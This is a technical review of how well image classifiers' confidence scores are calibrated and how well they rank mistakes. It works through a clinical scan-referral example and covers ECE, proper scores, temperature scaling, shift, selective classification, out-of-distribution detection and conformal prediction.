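The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort the test inputs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compare the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the $n$ inputs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

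For simplicity, let the scan classifier state only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Scans | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 672 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **900** | **0.90** | | **0.043** |

The classifier is overconfident at every level, by 4.3 percentage points on average.

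Real networks rarely give two inputs the same confidence, so whoever measures calibration has to choose how to group the inputs into bins. Merging bins can hide miscalibration, because too much confidence in one group cancels too little in another. Here all three gaps have the same direction, so a single bin with all 1,000 scans still gives 0.943 − 0.900 = 0.043. Splitting bins can raise the ECE. Suppose that 0.70 were the average confidence in a bin of 50 scans at 0.65, of which 36 were right, and 50 at 0.75, of which 32 were right. In separate bins, the gaps would be 0.07 and 0.11, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.050.

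That increase may be due to chance. If the two halves had the same true accuracy, they would still differ by four or more correct answers nearly half the time. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, explain why chance also pushes the ECE upwards. The measured accuracy in a bin is the true accuracy plus some noise, and taking the absolute value turns noise in either direction into a positive gap. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same three levels of confidence would have an average measured ECE of about 0.009 on 1,000 scans and nearly 0.03 on 100.

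Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed this bias for a version of the measure that squares the gaps. Each bin adds a bias of roughly $1/n$, so $B$ bins add roughly $B/n$. Meteorologists had long known that they could estimate the bias and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues proved that this correction reduces the number of test examples needed from proportional to $B$ to proportional to $\sqrt{B}$. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of inputs than with bins of equal width, which put most of the inputs in the top bin.

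Gupta and Ramdas think it highly unlikely that the noise would favour one calibration method over another. That is reasonable for two corrections of the same network, but not for networks with different accuracies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) showed that the bias is smaller for more accurate networks. In its comparison of many networks on ImageNet, after a standard correction of their confidence, the ECE rose or fell with the error rate depending on the number of bins, so the same predictions could support opposite conclusions about whether accurate networks are well calibrated.

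### Measures without bins

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a classifier's probabilities can change its ECE greatly. Suppose half of all patients need referral and a program gives every patient a probability of 0.5. The program is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 0.501 to the patients who need referral and 0.499 to the rest, its ECE jumps to 0.499, because everyone given 0.501 needs referral and no one given 0.499 does.

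*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes measuring the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, which is the smallest average change to the probabilities that would make them calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Smoothed versions of the calibration error can approximate it.

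One of these is Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes. For every input, SmoothECE takes the difference between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the confidence. It then averages these differences over inputs with similar confidence, giving the closest ones the most weight. It sets the width of the neighbourhood equal to the resulting calibration error, which a short search can find, so the tester doesn't have to choose bins or a width. SmoothECE still has sampling error, and it measures only calibration. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that its plots make some corrections hard to compare because they don't show how well the corrected probabilities separate one case from another.

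### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures cover both properties. With two classes, the Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability that a patient needs referral and $y$ is 1 if the patient needs it and 0 if not. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the test set, and is also the usual training loss. Lower is better for both.

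| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan classifier | 0.043 | 0.083 | 0.307 |
| Always "no referral", confidence 0.8 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |

The useless program is better calibrated than the scan classifier but has a worse Brier score and log loss. The scan classifier's 28 mistakes at confidence 0.99 account for a third of its Brier score and 42% of its log loss. A single confident mistake can add at most 1 to the Brier total, but it can add an unlimited amount to the log loss.

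To see what the Brier score rewards, take a group of patients who all receive the probability $p$, and let $q$ be the share who need referral. The average score in the group is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only if $p = q$, so stating the true probability gives a better expected score than stating any other. A score with this property is called strictly proper. Log loss is also strictly proper.

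Averaged over all groups, $(p-q)^2$ is the miscalibration. The other term, $q(1-q)$, is small when the groups are nearly pure, meaning that almost everyone in them needs referral or almost no one does. Comparing it with the same expression for the whole population gives the full split:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score for always stating the overall share, and on the test set that score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Discrimination is the improvement from sorting patients into groups with different needs. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits this split to Murphy (1973) and its extension to every proper score to Bröcker (2009). The always-"no referral" program has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its score is 0.16. The scan classifier's discrimination exceeds its miscalibration by 0.077.

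Serious methods can also improve calibration while worsening discrimination. Gupta and Ramdas reported in 2022 that histogram binning, applied to each class separately, was the best way to correct the class-wise calibration of several image classifiers. The method replaces every probability in a bin with the share of held-back examples in that bin that belong to the class. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, rescored the same classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table gives averages over seven networks, with the scores multiplied by 100.

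| Data | Correction | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Histogram binning | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Histogram binning | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 48.3% |
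| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.703 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning had by far the lowest miscalibration, but it more than doubled the number of mistakes. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the original probability rises, did much better once Resin smoothed its steps. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, found the same advantage for smooth corrections over bins across nearly 2,000 experiments. They rank each method by how much it improves a proper score, and attribute some of the contradictory results in earlier papers to the ECE's sensitivity to design choices.

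### Whether modern networks are overconfident

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that newer networks were no longer well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and ECE grew as networks became deeper or wider.

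One explanation for overconfidence is that a network that already labels almost all of its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same pictures got worse.

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models four years later and did not find the same trend. Several of the most accurate models, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones. Pretraining on far more images had no consistent effect on calibration, so the researchers suspected that network design mattered most.

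Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer models were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). But when the researchers fine-tuned networks on four kinds of medical image, including retinal scans, the more accurate designs were also better calibrated.

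Details of training can affect calibration as much as the model's design. CutMix, a common training technique, pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels. *OA-CutMix* (2026) changes the mixed labels to better match the picture's contents, which reduced average ECE from 9.1% to 4.3% for ResNets and from 8.8% to 3.3% for DeiT, a type of Vision Transformer.

The 2017 finding that modern deep networks are overconfident is out of date as a general claim about image classifiers, though some papers still repeat it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, calls modern deep networks "systematically overconfident" and cites Guo and colleagues. A clinic can't infer from a network's age or accuracy whether its confidence is too high or too low.

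### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised the simplest correction, temperature scaling:

1. Keep back some labelled inputs that played no part in training.
2. Divide all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax.
3. Choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the held-back inputs.
4. Use the same $T$ for every later input.

A temperature above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the logits, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

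If the held-back scans had the same confidences and mistakes as the test scans, the best temperature for the scan classifier would be about 1.46. The scan with logits of 3.1 and 0.9 would then have logits of 2.12 and 0.62, and its confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.82. The other two confidence levels, 0.99 and 0.70, would fall to 0.96 and 0.64. The ECE would drop from 0.043 to 0.008. One temperature can't correct each group separately, so the lowest group, where 68% of the labels are right, would be worse calibrated at 0.64 than it was at 0.70.

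Temperature scaling is often enough in practice. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-back pictures and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling also works on underconfident networks. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. More elaborate corrections did better on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most dependable on the medical images, which often provided few examples for fitting. The benefit was smaller for retinal scans, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound than for photographs of skin.

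### Calibration after a change of population

A correction fitted on one population may be wrong for another. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a patient a 0.90 probability of needing referral, in a population where 20% of patients need it. At a clinic where only 5% do and nothing else has changed, the odds shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.20/0.80} \approx 0.21$$

A "referral" label with confidence 0.90 is now right only 65% of the time, because its odds of being right have fallen from 9:1 to 1.9:1. A "no referral" label with the same confidence is now right about 98% of the time. The classifier is overconfident in the first label and underconfident in the second, and no temperature can correct both. Adding a constant to the "referral" logit can correct both if the clinic knows the new proportion of referral cases.

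No such formula exists for a new camera or a different way of preparing images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of methods under such shifts. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and the methods that most improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily help on shifted data. Minderer and colleagues saw the same decline in later models, but it was slower for some of the newest designs.

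Hekler and colleagues' underconfident models were an exception. Their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. A shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling can remove this benefit. It raised the ECE of one model, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of image damage. The benefit also seems to depend on pretraining with many similar images. After fine-tuning on photographs of skin, the same model designs became less well calibrated as image damage made them less accurate.

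Results on artificially damaged images may not hold for real changes in the data, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. One task was grading diabetic eye disease in photographs taken in other places and with other equipment. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, the most effective step was adding pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-back set used to fit the correction. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary ones worked well. Adding them worsened calibration on familiar data in several tasks, including the retinal one. When the researchers averaged three models, the texture pictures often made calibration worse, and applying temperature scaling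 to each model before averaging worked better.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that methods designed specifically for shifts did not reliably beat simpler ones. A newer method of this type, *TrustMix* (2026), had the lowest or joint lowest ECE on severely damaged CIFAR and ImageNet pictures, although its log loss was not always the best. Testing it on images from several hospitals would make the evidence more convincing. Meanwhile, a clinic with a new camera should label some of its own scans and remeasure calibration.

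### One patient or a group

Even perfect calibration describes a group, not the individual cases in it. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains that the definition pools all cases with the same stated probability, even if their true probabilities differ. Of the patients with a calibrated 0.90, half might have a probability of 0.8 and half a probability of 1. Even with 20,000 such patients, the clinic could estimate the group's rate to within half a percentage point without learning how the probabilities vary within it. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) makes the same point about scores for violent offenders, where a published risk interval applies to the whole group with the same score.

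People disagree about whether a single patient has a probability at all. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. One approach uses the death rate among people like Sam. But people of his age, people who smoke as he does and people who exercise as he does have different death rates, and the data don't determine which group is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Matching Sam on more characteristics doesn't solve it, because the group shrinks until he is alone in it. The problem matters in practice because, according to *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010), valid medical methods can give the same person very different risks.

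Dawid's other approach starts with a forecast for each individual and tests the forecasts against what happens in groups. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance is calibrated over all days but fails a test on only the odd days. Tests on more and more such subsets eventually leave essentially one acceptable set of forecasts. These forecasts still depend on what information the forecaster may use, and usually nobody can compute them. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains philosophically problematic but can still be useful.

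Haghighat and colleagues' method for making models agree draws on the argument in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022). That paper accepts that individual probabilities are unknowable. For example, the chance of rain might be one half every day, or God might have chosen the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is 0 or 1. Rain records alone could never distinguish these two cases. The paper's corrections therefore guarantee that two models will end up agreeing about almost everyone, but not that either model is right.

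*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. If a probability always belongs to a model, two models can give Sam different risks without contradicting each other. That is a sensible interpretation of the numbers, but a doctor still has to choose which model to use. A proper score on held-back patients can at least show which model does better overall. Checking calibration separately by patient age or camera type, for example, can reveal groups for whom the stated confidence is wrong.

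Good models will still disagree about some patients. Roth and colleagues expect few such cases, so an institution could have a panel of experts review each one.

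## Whether confidence can pick out the mistakes

A clinic that can pay specialists to check some of its scans will want them to check the ones the classifier gets wrong. Confidence scores can identify these scans if mistakes get lower scores than correct answers, even if every score is too high.

### Ranking and calibration

The program that always answers "no referral" with confidence 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on the test set, but it gives every scan the same confidence, so its scores don't help in choosing which scans to check. Conversely, squaring every confidence score of a well-calibrated classifier would ruin its calibration but keep the scans in the same order, so the scores would be as useful as before for choosing which scans to check.

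Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, improves calibration and hardly changes how predictions rank by confidence. It is guaranteed to preserve the ranking completely only when there are two classes, where confidence depends on the margin alone, although *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) states this without the restriction. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example of two images with class probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The first has the higher confidence. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives confidences of 0.70 and 0.75, so the second image now ranks first. Ranking by the gap between the top two probabilities would have put the second image first even before scaling.

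Such reversals seem to matter little in practice. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets. The temperature-scaled score did almost exactly as well as plain softmax confidence.

### When to abstain

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. Let a mistake cost 1 and an abstention cost $d$, for example the price of having a doctor read the scan. If the label is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. The program should therefore answer when

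$$1-p < d$$

The rule works only if the program has the correct value of $p$. Suppose $d$ is 0.15. The scan classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on 200 scans, which implies a 10% chance of a mistake. That is below $d$, so the program would answer them, but it gets 20% of them wrong. Answering the 900 scans with a confidence of at least 0.90 gives a loss of 68 from mistakes and 15 from abstentions, or 83 in total. Answering only the 700 scans at 0.99 gives a loss of 28 plus 45, or 73.

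A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from labelled data. Confidence must then generally be higher for correct answers than for mistakes, but it doesn't need to be calibrated. In this approach, called selective classification, the classifier answers when its confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) traces the approach from Chow to Geifman and El-Yaniv, who applied it to deep networks in 2017. Papers call the share of cases answered "coverage" and the error rate among those cases "selective risk".

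| Lowest confidence answered | Answered share | Mistakes among answered scans | Error rate among answered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 70% | 28 | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 68 | 7.6% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv also showed how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For example, a clinic might accept an error rate of up to 5%. At the 0.99 threshold, the classifier made 28 mistakes in 700 scans, or 4%, but the clinic can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5.4%. It would need more labelled scans or a stricter threshold.

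Trying many thresholds makes it harder to guarantee a low error rate, because one of them may look good by luck. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labelled images on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and divided the permitted 5% risk of a false guarantee equally among them. With that correction, even a threshold that produces no mistakes needs at least 171 answered images to guarantee an error rate below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images and the best combination of score and threshold, the classifier answered 85% of the test images and got 2% of those wrong, so the guarantee was quite conservative. The guarantee applies to the average error rate in the same population, not to any single image or to a clinic with different patients.

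### Measures of ranking

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks predictions without fixing a threshold. Here it is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The scan classifier's 900 correct answers and 100 mistakes form 90,000 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 53,504 of them and the same confidence in 27,392, so

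$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{53{,}504 + 27{,}392/2}{90{,}000} \approx 0.75$$

A perfect ranking would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5, which is also the score of the program with constant confidence.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate on the cases a classifier answers, averaged over every possible share of cases answered. A lower AURC is better. The scan classifier's AURC is about 0.049 if scans with equal confidence are ordered randomly.

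AUROC and AURC can favour different methods because AUROC doesn't depend on how many mistakes the classifier makes. A method that makes the classifier worse can raise AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared ConfidNet, an extra network trained to estimate confidence, with averaging a classifier's softmax outputs over many runs with dropout switched on. Earlier published results gave ConfidNet the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and gave the better AURC on both datasets.

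They can also disagree when accuracy is equal. Take ten predictions, three of them wrong, and rank them from most to least confident:

| Ranking | Positions of the mistakes | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 10 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

AUROC favours A, which puts two mistakes at the very bottom. AURC favours B, because A's most confident answer is wrong. A mistake at position $r$ among $n$ predictions adds

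$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=r}^{n}\frac{1}{t}$$

to the AURC. With 1,000 predictions, a mistake at the top adds about 11 times as much as one in the middle.

Traub and colleagues think this weight is excessive. Their alternative, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), counts the answered mistakes as a share of all cases instead of the answered ones. Averaged over every answered share, this comes to

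$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. A mistake at the top now adds only about twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. The scan classifier scores 0.028, compared with 0.005 for a perfect ranking of the same predictions and 0.05 for a random one.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six data sets. On CIFAR-10, AURC had rated one method better than another even though it was less accurate and worse at ranking its correct answers above its mistakes, because the other method made a few very confident mistakes. The pictures behind those mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring faults in the test set. AUGRC is the better choice for comparing methods in general, but a clinic that has already chosen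 a confidence threshold needs the error rate and the share of cases answered at that threshold.

### Plain softmax confidence and its rivals

Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores from several research fields whose methods had rarely been compared. Their tests covered damaged images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. No published method beat the softmax baselines across this range. Specialised methods did better only when the test images belonged to new classes.

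They also found that many researchers had understated the baseline's performance because of rounding. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that they are rounded to exactly 1 when stored as 32-bit numbers, and their order is lost. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. Using 64-bit numbers fixes the problem, and applying a temperature before softmax reduces it.

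Other studies mostly agree. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced score consistently beat softmax across a wide range of medical data sets. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) cites evidence that softmax confidence works well even for networks trained with their own abstention mechanism. Traub and colleagues, however, found that averaging over dropout runs improved on a single softmax output in most settings, though this takes many runs per image. *ViLU* (2025) reports that, for CLIP, a softmax-type score beat some more complex ones, but methods that learn from data to predict failures did better than both.

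Two papers from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether a network's internal features can help pick out its mistakes. Gogulapati measured how far each picture's features lay from the average for its predicted class. Softmax confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.923, while a combination that included the distance had 0.881. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that their combination matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests under distribution shift and did only slightly worse in the other three.

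The results probably differ because they measured different things. Shin and Kim found that the directions in feature space that separate the classes mostly repeat what softmax already contains. They therefore remove the 512 directions with the most variation. In the remaining directions, they measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. They also choose the weight of this signal to maximise AUROC on ordinary images. Gogulapati combined signals using a standard statistical fit that does not optimise ranking, which may be why adding a signal made the combination worse. Gogulapati's result also comes from one network and one data set.

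Softmax confidence is still the baseline against which other scores are compared, and they often improve on it only slightly. Shin and Kim tested their method on two networks of the same design. It raised AUROC by 0.42 percentage points for the network whose confidence ranked mistakes worse and by 0.08 for the other. The largest gains came under natural shifts, such as artistic renditions of familiar objects. Kalita and Singh cite a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no score was always best, so a clinic with a new camera would have to compare scores on its own labelled scans.

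### Inputs unlike anything in training

The scan classifier will eventually receive a photograph of a disease that was not in its training data, or one taken with the lens cap on. It will still output "referral" or "no referral", perhaps with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are designed to flag such inputs. Most use either the logits, on the assumption that the network will have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, or the internal features, on the assumption that these will be far from the features of the training images.

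Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach tests whether an input comes from a different population. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs without learning what distinguishes both from aeroplanes, so it may respond to an aeroplane as it would to a typical cat.

When a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, a standard feature-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Logit-based detectors tested on 14 ImageNet models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Detectors also often reject familiar images, since a photograph that shows several objects can make a network unsure of the label.

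The usual repairs have problems of their own:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images helped with many new classes, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.
- Epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from too little training data, shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited cats and dogs it would vanish, and aeroplanes would still exist.
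- An extra "anything else" class works only if the examples used to train it resemble what turns up later.
- A generative model can estimate how probable an image is in the training population, but detection also depends on how probable it is in the other population, which nobody has specified.

Detection improves slowly as models get larger. To estimate the best possible result, the researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with the largest model, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. A more flexible classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses, so the researchers go too far in calling this gap irreducible for any detector that uses the same features.

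The main argument is sound, though it is more convincing against a general-purpose alarm than a specific one. A clinic can predict most kinds of useless photographs it will receive, such as those of closed eyes or lens caps, and train a separate check on examples of them, but a rare disease that nobody thought to include is much harder to catch this way.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues object that out-of-distribution (OOD) tests reward a detector for rejecting a slightly unusual image that the classifier gets right, and for accepting an ordinary one that the classifier gets wrong.

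### Two scores instead of one

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the detection of wrong labels and of inputs from unknown classes together. The system accepts a prediction only if it passes separate thresholds on two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and another, usually softmax confidence, for whether the label is correct. An accepted prediction counts as a success only if the input belongs to a known class and the label is correct.

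From these counts they calculate two quantities. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are successes, and recall is the number of successes as a share of all familiar inputs. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the evaluation data. DS-AURC similarly uses the lowest error rate that any pair achieves at each share of inputs answered. Two scores can't do worse than one on these measures, because one of the thresholds can always be set so low that it rejects nothing. Only the size of the gain is therefore informative.

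For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the best second score lowered AURC from 0.368 to 0.313 when the unfamiliar images, such as digits and textures, were very different from the training images. It helped less when they were similar to the training images, and so harder to recognise as unfamiliar, lowering AURC only from 0.203 to 0.196.

A fairer experiment chose the thresholds on one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them on another, handwritten digits:

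| Scores used | F1 with thresholds chosen beforehand | F1 with the best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| OOD score | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still gained about one point over the better single score. Knowing the right thresholds would have added nearly six more points, but a clinic cannot know them before the unfamiliar inputs arrive.

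### Sets of labels with a guarantee

A classifier that is unsure can also give several candidate labels. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, chooses these sets so that they contain the correct label with a stated probability. The share of sets that do is the conformal coverage, a different quantity from the answered share. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of $1-\alpha$:

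1. Keep back $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score $s_i$, equal to one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the correct label surprised the classifier.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose own score, one minus its probability, is at most $q$.

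Suppose the clinic wants 95% coverage and has 999 calibration scans. Then $k = 0.95 \times 1000 = 950$. Suppose also that these scans have the same confidences and mistakes as the test set, with one fewer correct answer at 0.99:

| Score of the correct label | Scans | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 671 | 671 |
| 0.10 | 160 | 831 |
| 0.30 | 68 | 899 |
| 0.70 | 32 | 931 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 971 |
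| 0.99 | 28 | 999 |

The 950th score is 0.90, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.10. On the test set, the 700 scans with confidence 0.99 get one label and the other 300 get both. The sets contain the correct label for 972 of the 1,000 scans.

The proof assumes only that the 999 calibration scans and the new scan are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally probable. Independent scans from one population satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new scan's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the correct label exactly when that score is no higher than the 950th smallest calibration score, which means the new scan ranks 950 or lower. The probability of this is 950/1000, or 95%. Ties can only raise that probability, which is why the example exceeds its target.

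The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier. For the program that always outputs 0.8 for "no referral", the method reaches its target by putting both labels in every set, so the sets are valid but don't help identify the correct label.

The 95% is also an average over all patients. If 20% of patients need referral, the sets could contain the correct label for only 75% of them and still average 95%, as long as they contain it for everyone else. The clinic can fix this by calculating a separate $q$ from the calibration scans of each class. It can do the same for age groups or cameras if it has enough labelled scans of each. Without further assumptions, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual patient and still produce informative sets.

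In a two-class task, a set with both labels always contains the correct one, so every failure is a set with only one label. If 300 of 1,000 scans get both labels and the coverage is exactly 95%, the 50 failures are all among the 700 single-label sets, and about 7% of those are wrong. A doctor could easily misread a single-label set as 95% certain.

The guarantee also fails when the population changes, because the new scans are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. At a hospital where half of the patients need referral, the sets in the previous example would contain the correct label only 87.5% of the time, even if nothing else had changed. If the hospital knows the new proportions, it can reweight the calibration scores to correct for the change. With a new camera, the coverage could be almost anything, and no one can measure it until someone labels scans from that camera.

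### What people do with the signals

The benefit of a confidence score also depends on the person who reads it, since a doctor can ignore a useful warning or follow a misleading one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how physicians should rely on AI, compares five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. The paper reports that decisions improved when participants were told the AI's accuracy on similar past cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. The information about similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

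The original appears to be an earlier paper, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), because the number of participants and the five conditions match and the two papers share some authors. Its participants were members of the American public, not physicians. They judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000. Each made 40 judgements after ten practice ones, and most had help from a program that was right 80% of the time.

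| What participants saw | Average share of correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| AI prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI prediction and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| AI prediction and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Ordinary confidence scores therefore helped at least as much as accuracy on similar cases. The summary by Gurney and colleagues leaves out this finding.

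The results for confident mistakes are less encouraging than Gurney and colleagues suggest. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the confidence was misleadingly high for half of the AI's mistakes. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the confidence had 2.8 times the odds of following these confident mistakes, and those who saw the accuracy on similar cases had 1.9 times the odds. Showing accuracy on similar cases may have misled people less, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The benefit came from mistakes with suitably low confidence, where the odds of following the AI fell by about 40% to 45%.

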